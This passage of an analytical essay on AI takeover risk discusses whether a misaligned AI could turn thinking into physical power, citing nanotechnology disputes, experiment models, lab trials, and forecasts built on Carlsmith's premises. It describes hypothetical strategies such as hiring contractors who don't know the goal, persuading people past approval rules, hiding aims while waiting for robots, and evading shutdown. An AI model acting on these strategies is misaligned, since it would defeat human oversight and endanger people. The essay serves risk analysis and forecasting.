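| As now | 10 years | 9 years | 8.2 years |
| 10 times as fast | 2.8 years | 1.8 years | 1 year |
| 100 times as fast | 2.08 years | 1.08 years | 0.28 years |
| Unlimited | 2 years | 1 year | 0.2 years |

An AI that thinks 100 times as fast and needs only a tenth of the physical work would finish in a little over three months. The argument about the gap between thinking and building is therefore mostly about how much of the waiting a better thinker could avoid.

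Some of the delay comes from experiments. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) gives the example of drug development, where making a candidate takes days or weeks, testing it for toxicity takes weeks or months, and clinical trials take years. Good reasoning can suggest which drug to try, but somebody still has to test it. In physics, theorists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, but experimenters didn't detect it until 2012.

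People also have to learn skills that are hard to write down, which researchers call tacit knowledge. An experienced biologist can see that cells look unhealthy but may struggle to explain how they can tell. In *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), titotal points out that much of practical research is finding out what went wrong with the last experiment. He doubts that any existing AI could work out that a careless colleague had been contaminating the samples.

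Obtaining materials and building factories also take time. Laboratories have to order parts and maintain equipment, and even after a prototype works, producing an arsenal takes much more work.

### The dispute over nanotechnology

The best-known argument about the physical gap concerns nanotechnology. In a 1991 thesis, Eric Drexler described factories that would build things molecule by molecule, using belts, gears and arms too small to see. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a research project that took up his ideas, hoped to build a desktop factory that would turn simple materials such as natural gas into large products with every atom in its intended place. Those products could include another factory. If each factory copied itself once a day, one would become more than a billion in 30 days, so nearly all the difficulty lies in building the first.

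Yudkowsky's takeover story, in which an AI orders proteins by mail and uses them to make a tiny factory, assumes that such machines are possible and that a superintelligence could do decades of research in a very short time. Living cells give some support to the idea that the machines are possible, since they already copy themselves and build complicated structures. A reader of titotal's review added that evolution produced cells through random mutation, while human engineers have designed engines and computer chips that evolution never found. A deliberate designer might combine the strengths of both. Cells are much weaker evidence that the research could be done quickly, because evolution took billions of years.

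titotal looked at how far the research had actually got. The Nanofactory Collaboration planned to finish three of its four stages by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. As far as he could tell, everything on its list of publications was theory or computer simulation. One paper simulated a tool for placing two carbon atoms on a diamond surface. A tool can't simply grip atoms, so it has to form a chemical bond with them and then break it. He compares this to laying a brick with your hand glued to it. In the simulations, the better of two designs failed to leave the atoms behind four times out of five. A later paper reported that a more advanced simulation had worked every time, which titotal found hard to believe.

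Only one experimental team joined the project, under Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham. It gave up on diamond after ten months because the surface is so hard to image that the researchers couldn't have told whether they had put the atoms in the right place. They moved to silicon and managed to flip a tiny mechanical switch. titotal guesses that at the current rate of research, nanofactories are at least 60 years away, if they are possible at all.

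This history is a good example of a practical problem that years of calculation didn't reveal. It is weaker evidence of how quickly a superintelligence could solve such problems, because the project was small and short of money. In his main discussion of AI, titotal also considers only about the next decade and assumes no intelligence explosion, though he expects slow experiments to hold back more advanced AI too. An AI could speed up experiments by building automated laboratories, but it would have to build them without nanotechnology.

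The blogger bhauth raises more basic objections in *grey goo is unlikely* (2023). ("Grey goo" means tiny machines that copy themselves out of control.) At the scale of a cell, large differences in temperature quickly even out, so a machine can't melt material in one spot as a 3D printer does. Metal parts soon corrode. Molecules flexible enough to control chemical reactions shake too much for a rigid arm to place them precisely. Moving parts clump together unless water surrounds them, but the proposed ways of building with diamond need a vacuum. bhauth argues that a machine designed to avoid all these problems would contain most of the working parts of a living cell and have little advantage over one.

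Critics replied that *grey goo is unlikely* takes the problems one at a time, whereas a design that changed several things at once might avoid many of them. An AI could also combine living cells, which multiply quickly, with rigid machines, which could make things that cells can't. Nobody has built a machine that would settle the matter. The objections in *grey goo is unlikely* make Yudkowsky's example doubtful, but bhauth doesn't claim that a superintelligence would have no other way to kill most of humanity.

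Readers of titotal's review disagreed about whether ruling out this example should change anyone's estimate. Some said Yudkowsky's prediction never depended on the example. Others answered that people should become at least slightly less confident when the example they offered as their clearest case fails. The second group is right if the example had any chance of working. Suppose an AI has five independent routes to physical power, each with a 20 percent chance of success. The chance that at least one works is 67 percent, and ruling one out lowers it to 59 percent. If the fastest route is ruled out, people would also have more time to respond to the others.

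### A model of research by experiment

Luuk, who works at the drug company Pfizer, tried to calculate how much intelligence helps when knowledge has to come from experiments. In his November 2026 paper, a simulated researcher chooses one hypothesis at a time and tests it. A successful test adds to the researcher's knowledge and may make new hypotheses testable. Every test in a given field takes the same time, however intelligent the researcher is.

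Intelligence affects only the choice of what to test. With probability β the researcher picks the best hypothesis available, and otherwise it picks at random. If a fraction *r* of the hypotheses are productive, the chance of picking a productive one is

$$\pi(\beta)=\beta+(1-\beta)r$$

The intelligence multiplier is the time a less intelligent researcher takes divided by the time a more intelligent one takes. Luuk sets β at 0.9 for a superintelligent researcher and 0.1 for a regular one. If *r* stays fixed, the multiplier between them is

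$$M=\frac{\pi(0.9)}{\pi(0.1)}=\frac{0.9+0.1r}{0.1+0.9r}$$

If every hypothesis is productive, *M* is 1, because neither researcher can choose badly. *M* is 1.7 if half are productive and 6.2 if one in twenty is. It cannot exceed 9, the ratio of the two values of β. Intelligence makes little difference on easy tasks because even someone who chooses badly soon succeeds.

In the full simulations, *r* changes as the researcher works through the hypotheses. A physical test takes 100 units of time, and any other test takes one unit:

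| Situation | Regular researcher | Superintelligent researcher | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge already available, no added dead ends | 22 | 12 | 1.8 |
| The same, with three dead ends added for every real hypothesis | 98 | 13 | 7.5 |
| Digital research | 90 | 11 | 8.6 |
| Digital research with required approvals | 146 | 52 | 2.8 |
| Physical research | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
| Physical research with required approvals | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

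The first two rows show why a large multiplier doesn't necessarily mean fast progress. Adding dead ends raises the multiplier from 1.8 to 7.5 because the regular researcher becomes much slower, while the superintelligent one gets no faster. In physical research, even a researcher that always makes the best choice needs 902 units, which is about nine tests in a row. Luuk concludes that a superintelligence's abilities in the physical world would grow over months to years.

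That conclusion depends on how long a test takes. The superintelligent researcher needs about ten years if each physical test takes a year, but about ten weeks if each takes a week. The ceiling of 9 also depends on the chosen values, and nobody has measured β for human scientists. If it were 0.01, the ceiling would be 90.

Thinking takes no time in the model, so the multiplier leaves out the savings from faster thought. In the ten-year example, a superintelligence might think 100 times as fast and, by choosing better experiments, finish the physical waiting 8.9 times as fast. The project would then take a little under four months. The two-year minimum applies only if a faster thinker needs as many experiments as a slower one.

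Luuk calls the fixed test time the model's strongest assumption. An AI might invent a faster way of testing. It would have to test the new method first, but later experiments could then be much quicker, and he accepts that the model leaves this out. The model also assumes that each test answers only one yes-or-no question. He thinks more informative experiments would change little, because the best researcher in his model already wastes almost no tests. But even that researcher needs a separate test for each productive hypothesis, so one that could settle ten of them with a single experiment could be faster.

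The simulated researcher also runs its tests one after another. An AI with enough equipment could run thousands at once, but Luuk replies that this doesn't shorten a single long experiment or a series in which each experiment depends on the last. He is probably right that some minimum time exists, but we can't use the model to work out whether it is weeks or decades for any particular technology.

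### What happened when novices used AI in a laboratory

In the largest public trial of AI help with practical biology, access to AI did not clearly help people complete the work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Half could use the internet, and half could also use leading AI models of mid-2025. The participants worked without guidance on a set of tasks that together represented a complex procedure. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the main series of tasks, compared with five in the internet-only group (6.6 percent).

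The AI group tended to get further through the steps. Combining the results from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching.

So few people finished that the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a benefit even if AI had doubled the odds of completing the main series. The trial also left out part of the physical work, because participants didn't have to set up a laboratory or obtain the materials. But AI has improved a great deal since mid-2025. Novices may also fail to notice when an AI is wrong, so the trial provides little evidence about what an AI could achieve with trained staff.

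Lack of practical skill seems to have been only part of the problem. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, the research groups SecureBio and RAND later studied the participants' conversations with the AI models and found that the models often gave incorrect advice. Newer models may give better advice, so this part of the gap could shrink faster than the part that depends on practical skill.

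AI seems to help more when the work is entirely on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) contrasts the laboratory trial with a study of computer-based biology tasks, in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so the difference between 4.16 and the laboratory trial's 1.4 doesn't measure how much less AI helps with physical work. But it fits the idea that AI can help people much more with planning an experiment than with carrying it out.

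### Developers' judgments about weapons

AI companies also assess whether their models could help people make weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 says the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model couldn't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

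Anthropic had already found this judgment difficult in June. A copy of its earlier system card, *Claude Fable 5*, describes the judgment as "much less clear" than for previous models and says that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, notes that Anthropic depends on labour-intensive human tests. The reviewers knew of no automated test for this threshold that was newer than May.

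Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) is more reassuring, but its evidence is weaker. Novices wrote plans for a hypothetical project with help from either Beam or its rival Kimi K3, and nobody did any laboratory work. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material help. The trial was small and one result was far from the others, so it could have missed a substantial effect.

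These assessments are mainly about people misusing AI. A misaligned AI might already have the knowledge that a human attacker lacks, but it would have more trouble getting materials and doing the physical work. War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* argues that AI tools don't remove the need for vital supplies, even where they outperform experts at some design tasks. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, there is no public evidence that an AI has started a biological weapons project by itself, obtained materials for one or run unsupervised experiments for that purpose.

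### Automated laboratories and robots

An AI that controlled laboratory robots would need fewer human helpers. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on writing code for a robot that measures and mixes liquids. Every model did better than the median human expert. In three real experiments, the robot produced the intended results with code from OpenAI's o4-mini-high. This is direct evidence that AI can control some physical work, but it covers one step of research, with equipment that people provided.

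OpenAI has since tested larger parts of the process. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes a test of how much of a simulated laboratory project the model can carry out alone. In another test, the model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a given hypothesis. Predicting results this way is close to the ability that β represents in Luuk's model, since an AI that could do it reliably could skip many experiments. But the test uses only 21 unpublished results from seven academics, which is too few to measure that ability precisely.

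Automation shortens the time spent waiting for people, but not the time spent waiting for things to grow or react. Suppose the two-year wait in the earlier example consists of 18 months of the first kind and six of the second, and that the people work 40 hours a week. Robots that worked at the same pace day and night would cut the 18 months to a little over four. If thinking were also 100 times as fast, the whole project would take about 11 months. Somebody would have to build the automated laboratory first, which titotal calls a massive undertaking.

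To replace human workers throughout the economy, an AI would need enormous numbers of robots, and forecasts of how soon it could have them differ widely. Buterin describes the AI in *AI 2027* as able to cover the world's forests with factories by 2030, while one of Byrnes's scenarios allows a few decades for building chips and robots. The timing depends mostly on how quickly robots and their factories can multiply. Going from a million robots to a billion takes about ten doublings, or about ten years if the number doubles every year and 30 if it doubles every three. Robots could speed this up by building more robots, but mines, power stations and chip factories would have to grow too.

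### Ways round the gap

An AI could avoid much of this work by using people and machines that already exist. If it had money, it could hire contractors and divide a project so that none of them knew what it was for. It might also be very good at persuading people. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

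This counts against the idea that trained people are already close to the limit of persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor's narrower prediction was that AI wouldn't be meaningfully better at persuading people to act against their own interests, and giving money away isn't always against a person's interests. Donating is also a single decision, whereas an AI attempting a takeover might need people to work for months and break the law while their friends and colleagues tried to talk them out of it.

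Luuk argues that persuasion gives an AI little power if no single person can hand over control of anything important. Suppose two people must independently approve a dangerous action, and an AI has a 30 percent chance of persuading each of them. Its chance of persuading both is 9 percent. But if it could try at 20 organisations without anyone raising the alarm, its chance of succeeding at least once would be about 85 percent. Approval rules therefore work much better if organisations warn each other about failed attempts.

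The gap is smallest when an AI can get what it needs through computers alone, or when the dangerous machinery already exists and the AI only needs access to it. Luuk accepts both exceptions. In his digital simulations, required approvals make the superintelligent researcher about five times slower and the regular one only 1.6 times slower, but approvals wouldn't slow an AI that could hack past them. The Hugging Face attack showed that AI agents can already break into another organisation's systems, although access to a company's computers is still far from control of an army. People narrow the gap when they put software in charge of factories and weapons.

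### Why an AI might have to wait

An AI that could defeat humanity might still need human workers. People run its power stations, repair its data centres and make its spare parts. If the AI killed them before robots could do these jobs, its hardware would eventually fail. It would have to wait for the robots or take control while keeping people at work. A large gap between thinking and building therefore makes sudden extinction less likely, but it lowers the chance of a takeover that most people survive by less. Byrnes thinks the wait could be short, because AIs running on existing chips could rebuild industry after very little preparation.

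The longer an AI had to hide its plans, the more likely people would be to discover them. If the chance of discovery were 2 percent each month, it would add up to about 6 percent over three months but 70 percent over five years. One reader of titotal's review thought that an AI could tolerate months of slow research if it stayed hidden. Over several years, though, it might have to compete with other AIs, and some of them might attempt a takeover even with little chance of success.

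However, an AI might not have to do anything suspicious while it waited. People want robots and automated factories for their own reasons, so it could do the work they gave it while they built what it needed. It would have to hide only its aims. If having less to hide cut the monthly chance of discovery to 0.2 percent, the chance over five years would be only 11 percent.

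## What happens when the three assumptions vary together

If an AI has to stay hidden for five years, people have more chances to discover it and rivals have five years to catch up. The gap between thinking and building therefore affects how much a lead helps, and so does takeoff speed. Several researchers have split the path to a takeover into steps and estimated the probability of each, but few of their steps correspond to a single assumption.

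### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known attempt is a report for Open Philanthropy, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021). It concerns "APS systems", which outperform the best people at some tasks that bring real power, such as science or political strategy. They also make plans and understand fairly accurately what they could gain from power over people. Joseph Carlsmith assigns a probability to each of the six premises in his argument, conditional on the ones before it. He multiplies these to get about a 5 percent chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future can be.

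Open Philanthropy published twelve reviews of the report, and most of the reviewers gave their own probabilities for the premises. The reviewers included Kokotajlo, Leopold Aschenbrenner and the philosopher David Thorstad. The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked superforecasters the same questions, and their median answers appear in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023).

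| By 2070, given the rows above | Carlsmith | Aschenbrenner | Kokotajlo | Thorstad | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can build APS systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 25% | 77% | 75% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 80% | 90% | 20% | 90% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than tempting ones that will | 40% | 40% | 75% | 0.1% | 58% |
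| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 65% | 90% | 30% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly everyone has permanently lost power | 40% | 20% | 95% | 0.5% | 5% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 50% | 98% | 98% | 40% |
| **Product** | 5% | 0.5% | 44% | 0.00002% | 0.2% |
| **Overall estimate given** | 5% | 0.5% | 65% | 0.00002% | 1% |

Kokotajlo's overall estimate is more than three million times Thorstad's. Most of the gap comes from two of Thorstad's answers. He wanted a better argument that AI systems would seek power (the third premise), and he doubted that people would permanently lose power (the fifth). If he had used Carlsmith's 40 percent for both, his total would have been about 0.7 percent, which is still low but tens of thousands of times higher than his actual estimate.

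The last premise is mostly a judgment about values, since someone might think a future run by AI could be good. A takeover requires only the first five. Multiplying their probabilities gives a takeover estimate of about 5.4 percent by 2070 using Carlsmith's numbers, and about half a percent using the superforecasters' medians.

Carlsmith describes his estimates as unstable. His total ranged from about 1 to 40 percent when he used low and high values for the premises, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note that his overall estimate had risen above 10 percent, but he didn't change the probabilities of the six premises. The first premise looks much more likely to be true after the AI progress since 2021, and treating it as certain would raise his original total to about 8 percent.

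### Where the three assumptions come in

None of the six premises is about takeoff speed, decisive advantage or the gap between thinking and building. Carlsmith loosely defines takeoff as the transition from some level of AI more advanced than 2021's to a much higher and riskier level. He says takeoff could be dramatic in several ways that don't have to occur together. For example, it could be fast without breaking from past trends or without leaving one company far ahead of the others. He thinks serious risk is possible without any of these features, though some people assume that existential risk requires some combination of them.

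All three assumptions still affect his fifth premise, the step from a trillion dollars of damage to permanent loss of power. He gives it a probability of only 40 percent, partly because people might contain the damage and change their laws and practices in response, especially in a slower takeoff. Faster progress would leave less time for this and let a shorter lead provide a larger advantage. On the physical side, he points out that an AI might need laboratories, workers and factories, which are hard to hide. Takeoff speed also affects the fourth premise, because he expects people to see failures in weaker systems before anything causes a trillion dollars of damage.

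He treats decisive advantage more broadly than Bostrom does, since he doesn't require a single AI to dominate the world. He thinks people's position is precarious, whatever the takeoff was like, if nearly all of the most capable systems seek power and also drive most economic and scientific growth.

This limits how far the three assumptions can move his estimate. If the fifth premise were certain, the total would rise from 5 to 13 percent, and if the fourth were certain too, it would reach 20 percent. Someone who starts from his numbers can't get above 20 percent without changing their view of when APS systems will arrive, whether people will want them, how hard alignment is, or whether losing control would be a catastrophe.

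Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo disagree about the fifth premise by a factor of almost five. Aschenbrenner thought that correcting a misaligned AI would be relatively easy unless takeoff was very fast or many systems kept up the same deception for a long time. He expected many competing developers, better computer security and help from other AI. Kokotajlo thought that once AI had done a trillion dollars of damage, people would very probably lose control. The products of their probabilities for all the premises differ by a factor of about 84, so the other premises contribute a factor of almost 18. The largest part of that comes from their disagreement about when APS systems will arrive.

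### Two diagrams of the path

Barrett and Baum drew their six conditions as a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to study accidents at nuclear power plants. Some events in a fault tree require all the conditions below them, while others require only one. In this tree, the catastrophe happens only if an AI gains a decisive advantage and uses it unsafely, and each of these events requires three of the six conditions.

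One of the conditions in the diagram is that containment fails. Containment includes both measures that stop an AI from improving itself and measures that keep an already superintelligent AI from gaining a decisive advantage, such as other AIs that police it. A slower takeoff and stronger rivals would therefore both make containment less likely to fail. A single probability for this condition wouldn't show how much of it was due to takeoff speed.

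The diagram also includes things people could do to reduce the risk, some of which could also increase it. For example, Barrett and Baum suggest that people might enhance their own abilities to keep up with AI, but note that enhanced people might also build unsafe AI. A forecaster who raised the probability of human enhancement would have to change at least two parts of the tree.

A 2023 entry to an Open Philanthropy essay contest treats takeoff speed more directly. Its tree branches on four questions: how intense competition is, whether takeoff is fast, whether one AI or several come to dominate, and whether they are aligned. The essay defines takeoff as the period between AGI and an AI that nobody can defeat. This definition connects speed to decisive advantage, because the front-runner will have no rival if it gets through takeoff before its nearest competitor reaches AGI.

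| Competition and takeoff | One dominant AI | Misaligned, if one AI dominates | Misaligned, if several do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intense, fast | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| Intense, slow | 30% | 60% | 65% |
| Mild, fast | 75% | 65% | 70% |
| Mild, slow | 50% | 50% | 55% |

The entrants gave fast takeoff a 50 percent chance under intense competition and 30 percent under mild competition. Their probabilities, multiplied along each branch, imply that a single misaligned AI comes to dominate in about 44 percent of fast takeoffs and 21 percent of slow ones. Most of this difference comes from a higher chance that one AI dominates after a fast takeoff, and the rest from a higher chance of misalignment.

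However, all of these probabilities assume that an AI catastrophe happens. The entrants used public forecasts to estimate a 26 percent chance of such a catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2070, and they didn't make this estimate depend on takeoff speed. The tree therefore shows how speed might change the kind of catastrophe, but not how much a slower takeoff would reduce the total risk. It also has no branch for the gap between thinking and building. The entrants' final estimate of the chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe from loss of control was 5.7 percent, again if AGI arrives by 2070.

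### An invented example

To see the effect of all three assumptions together, we can return to the four-part chain and give it invented numbers. Suppose that a misaligned AI tries to gain power with probability 0.5. Let takeoff speed determine whether people fail to correct it in time, let the difficulty of gaining a decisive advantage determine whether one is attainable, and let the physical gap determine whether the AI can get what it needs. Each of these three links is 0.9 on a pessimistic assumption and 0.4 on an optimistic one. With three pessimistic assumptions, the result is

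$$0.5\times0.9\times0.9\times0.9=0.36$$

| Pessimistic assumptions | Takeover by seizure of power | With an independent 5% for slow loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 36% | 40% |
| Two | 16% | 20% |
| One | 7% | 12% |
| None | 3% | 8% |

A person who became optimistic about all three would lower their estimate of a seizure of power more than tenfold. Their total estimate, which includes a 5 percent chance of slow loss of control, would fall only fivefold, from 40 to 8 percent, because none of the three changes affects that 5 percent here.

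The size of each drop depends on the order in which the person changes their mind. The first change lowers the estimate by 20 points, the second by 9 and the third by 4, although all three changes are the same size. There is therefore no single number of points "due to" takeoff speed. It seems to matter five times as much if the person reconsiders it first as it does if they reconsider it last.

### Why the links move together

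Most people aren't sure which value is right for each link. Suppose someone thinks the pessimistic and optimistic values are equally likely. If the links are independent, each averages 0.65 and the overall estimate is about 14 percent. If the values are always all high or all low, the overall estimate is the average of 36 and 3 percent, or about 20 percent. The second estimate is higher only because the links vary together, since the person is equally unsure about each link in both cases.

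The three assumptions are probably connected, since a large gap between thinking and building gives rivals time to respond, and a slow takeoff makes a short lead less of an advantage. If the optimistic answer is right for one assumption, it is therefore more likely to be right for the others.

One assumption can also change several links directly. In the example, moving from a small physical gap to a large one lowers the estimate from 36 to 16 percent if it affects only the AI's access to physical means. If the extra time also lowers each of the other two links from 0.9 to 0.6, the estimate falls to 7 percent, the same as if two of the three assumptions had become optimistic.

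Some connections work the other way. In a fast takeoff, a very capable AI might arrive while the world still has few robots and automated factories. In a slow one, people would have more time to correct it, but they would also have more time to hand factories and weapons over to software. Carlsmith notes that automated infrastructure would be easier for a misaligned AI to control than infrastructure that needs human workers. If a fast takeoff always came with poor physical means and a slow one with good ones, and decisive advantage was unrelated to either, the average in the example would be about 12 percent. (More time can also fail to help with correction, as Gan's model shows when safety research achieves nothing.)

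The three assumptions probably shift the risk estimate in the same direction more often than not, at least when we compare takeoffs of weeks with takeoffs of many years. This is less clear when we compare one year with three, because two more years of building robots could matter as much as two more years of safety research.

### Objections to multiplying many steps

Yudkowsky and others at MIRI use the term "multiple stage fallacy" for the common mistake of splitting an event into many steps, giving each a moderate probability, multiplying them and treating the small result as a finding. Carlsmith accepts that several biases could make his own estimate too low.

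Most importantly, a forecaster has to judge each step as if all the earlier ones had happened, which is hard to imagine. In the invented example, each of the three links has a probability of 65 percent before anything has happened. But if the links are all high or all low together, an AI that has already escaped correction is more likely to be in the dangerous kind of world. The probability that a decisive advantage is attainable then rises to 75 percent, and if it is attainable, the probability of physical means rises to 82 percent. Multiplying 65, 75 and 82 percent by the initial 50 percent gives the correct answer, 20 percent. A forecaster who used 65 percent for all three links would get 14 percent.

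People may also avoid very high probabilities. If someone never goes above 90 percent for any step, the overall probability can't exceed 59 percent with five steps or 35 percent with ten, however strong the evidence is. To check for this, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises and again got about 5 percent. This was a weak test, as he acknowledges, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

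The same bias can make a risk look too high if the steps listed are requirements for survival. Soares thinks survival should be treated as the outcome that needs many things to go right. Someone who gave each of four such requirements an 80 percent chance would put humanity's chance of survival at only 41 percent. Part of the disagreement is therefore about whether to list the requirements for catastrophe or for survival. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares agrees that the risk is at least 5 percent but calls this number "much too low". He used three steps in his own review, with probabilities of 85, 95 and 95 percent, and put the total risk above 77 percent.

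A reader made a similar objection more bluntly in the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. A 5 percent estimate means being about 95 percent confident that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which the reader thought was far too confident. Carlsmith replied that refusing to split a claim into parts is also risky, because it can hide how many things have to be true. That is a fair answer, since some events do need many conditions, and a forecaster who judges the whole story at once may believe it because it is vivid.

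One way to check for bias is to ask people for an overall estimate as well as a probability for each premise. Kokotajlo's premises multiply to 44 percent, but his overall estimate was 65 percent. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2 percent, but their median overall estimate was 1 percent. In both cases the overall estimate is higher, as critics of multiplication would expect, but it isn't necessarily better. Multiplying the median answers to several questions doesn't generally give the median of each person's own product. An overall estimate can also include routes that the premises leave out, such as a takeover by AI that doesn't meet the definition of an APS system. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such routes.

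The superforecasters' answers also depended heavily on the question. According to *Superforecasting the premises*, they gave a 6 percent chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 if AGI arrives by 2070. That is six times their estimate for the six premises, but the deadline is 130 years later and the question assumes that AGI arrives.

### Uncertainty about the numbers themselves

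In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), the health economist Alex Bates, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum as Froolow, makes a different criticism of these calculations. Bates argues that forecasters hide an important pattern by multiplying one best guess for each step. A very low value at any step makes the whole product low. If one step has a probability of 10 percent, the total risk cannot exceed 10 percent, even if every other step is certain.

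Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk about steps like Carlsmith's, without his 2070 deadline. Multiplying the survey's central answers gave a risk of 18.7 percent. Bates then built 5,000 artificial forecasts by picking a random respondent's answer for each step. About half of them gave a risk below 3 percent, and around 5 percent gave a risk of 50 percent or more. The method comes from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why people have seen no alien civilisations. They argued that the expected number of civilisations can be large even when there is a good chance that there are none.

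*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* reports a headline figure of 1.6 percent, calculated from the geometric mean of the odds, which gives very low estimates much more influence than an ordinary average does. One commenter asked whether it makes sense to average across possible worlds this way. The doubt is justified if the figure is meant as the overall chance of catastrophe. If the true risk is equally likely to be 1 percent or 50 percent, the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a risk of about 9 percent, but the overall chance of catastrophe is about 25.5 percent, and a person placing a bet should use that second number.

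Uncertainty about independent steps doesn't lower the ordinary average. The average of the products equals the product of the averages, so the earlier example gave 14 percent whether we averaged before or after multiplying. In Bates's simulations, the ordinary average stayed close to the contest sponsor's estimate of 15 percent. The simulations therefore support Bates's claim that the risk may well be very low, but they don't show that the overall chance of catastrophe is 1.6 percent.

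Choosing the answers separately also removes any correlation between them. A simulated forecast can combine one person's near certainty that alignment is easy with another's near certainty that a misaligned AI would win, even if nobody holds both views. If people who are pessimistic about one step tend to be pessimistic about the next, keeping each person's answers together would raise the average risk, as it did in the invented example, but it wouldn't necessarily make low-risk worlds rarer. When the links in that example are all high or all low together, there is a 50 percent chance that the risk is only 3 percent.

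Other readers objected that the simulations vary the numbers but keep the same list of steps. A small doubt about the list can matter more than a large doubt about a number. A 10 percent chance that the list had missed a route with a 50 percent risk would raise an estimate of 1.6 percent to about 6.4 percent. Bates agreed that the risk of something going badly wrong after AGI is well above 1.6 percent, but wasn't sure that a better list would raise the risk of this particular catastrophe. For example, some missing routes involve people misusing AI, which could happen instead of a takeover.

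The simulations may be most useful for showing which question to study. Bates compared the low-risk forecasts with the high-risk ones to find which answers best distinguished them. Among the steps that concern an out-of-control AI, the most informative was whether its power-seeking would grow until it had overpowered humanity. Self-described experts put the chance that people couldn't stop such an AI at roughly three in four, while other respondents put it at about one in two. This step is the same as Carlsmith's fifth premise, where takeoff speed, decisive advantage and the gap between thinking and building all matter. A survey that asked about each of the three separately would show which one people were uncertain about.

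## Whether these assumptions explain the disagreement

The closest thing to such a survey is a 2023 experiment in which 22 people who disagreed about AI risk spent eight weeks trying to find out why. The results suggest that takeoff speed and the gap between thinking and building divide people, but beliefs about the goals AI will have and about how much a theoretical argument can prove seem to divide them at least as much. A 2026 study of podcast interviews had broadly similar results. Decisive advantage gets less attention in both.

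### The adversarial collaboration

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024; journal version in *Risk Analysis*, 2025), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents worked together to find out what would change their minds. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, and the eleven "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two subject experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

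Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a near-total collapse lasting at least a million years. This differs from the chance of AI takeover because it excludes takeovers that most people survive and includes extinction through human misuse of AI. Over the eight weeks, the concerned group's median fell from 25 to 20 percent and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited how governments and the public were responding to AI risk.

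The disagreement doesn't seem to come mainly from misunderstanding. By the end, each group could summarise the other's best arguments in much the same terms the other used.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their estimates. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas and made forecasts on the most promising, nearly all about events by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues gave each question two scores. One, *value of information*, is how much the answer would change one person's estimate on average, weighted by how likely that person thinks each answer is. A question about a shocking event therefore scores low if that person considers the event almost impossible. For example, the median sceptic would raise their estimate from 0.1 to 1.3 percent if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate incidents, but gave this only a 0.25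 percent chance.

*Value of discrimination* is how much the answer would narrow the gap between two people. The best question on this score was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. Take a sceptic whom the report calls Blake, at 0.2 percent, and a concerned participant called Yael, at 22.9 percent. If evaluators reached that conclusion, Blake would go to 0.22 percent and Yael to 30.5. If they didn't, Blake would stay at about 0.2 and Yael would drop to 19.4. Combining their forecasts gives a 22 percent chance that the evaluators reach it, so the expected gap is

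$$0.222\times30.3+0.778\times19.2\approx21.7\text{ points}$$

That is about one point less than the original 22.7. On the logarithmic scale that Rosenberg and colleagues use, the reduction is about 5 percent. Most of the reduction comes from concerned participants becoming less worried if the warning never arrives, not from sceptics becoming more worried.

| Question (by 2030 unless stated) | Concerned median | Sceptic median | Typical change in the gap |
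|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 5.4% narrower |
| AI reaches a milestone in robotics | 20% | 5% | 2.8% narrower |
| AI creates and deploys new AI software by itself | 10% | 2% | 1.6% narrower |
| The computing power needed for top performance in some field falls a hundredfold within a month | 15% | 2% | 1.4% narrower |
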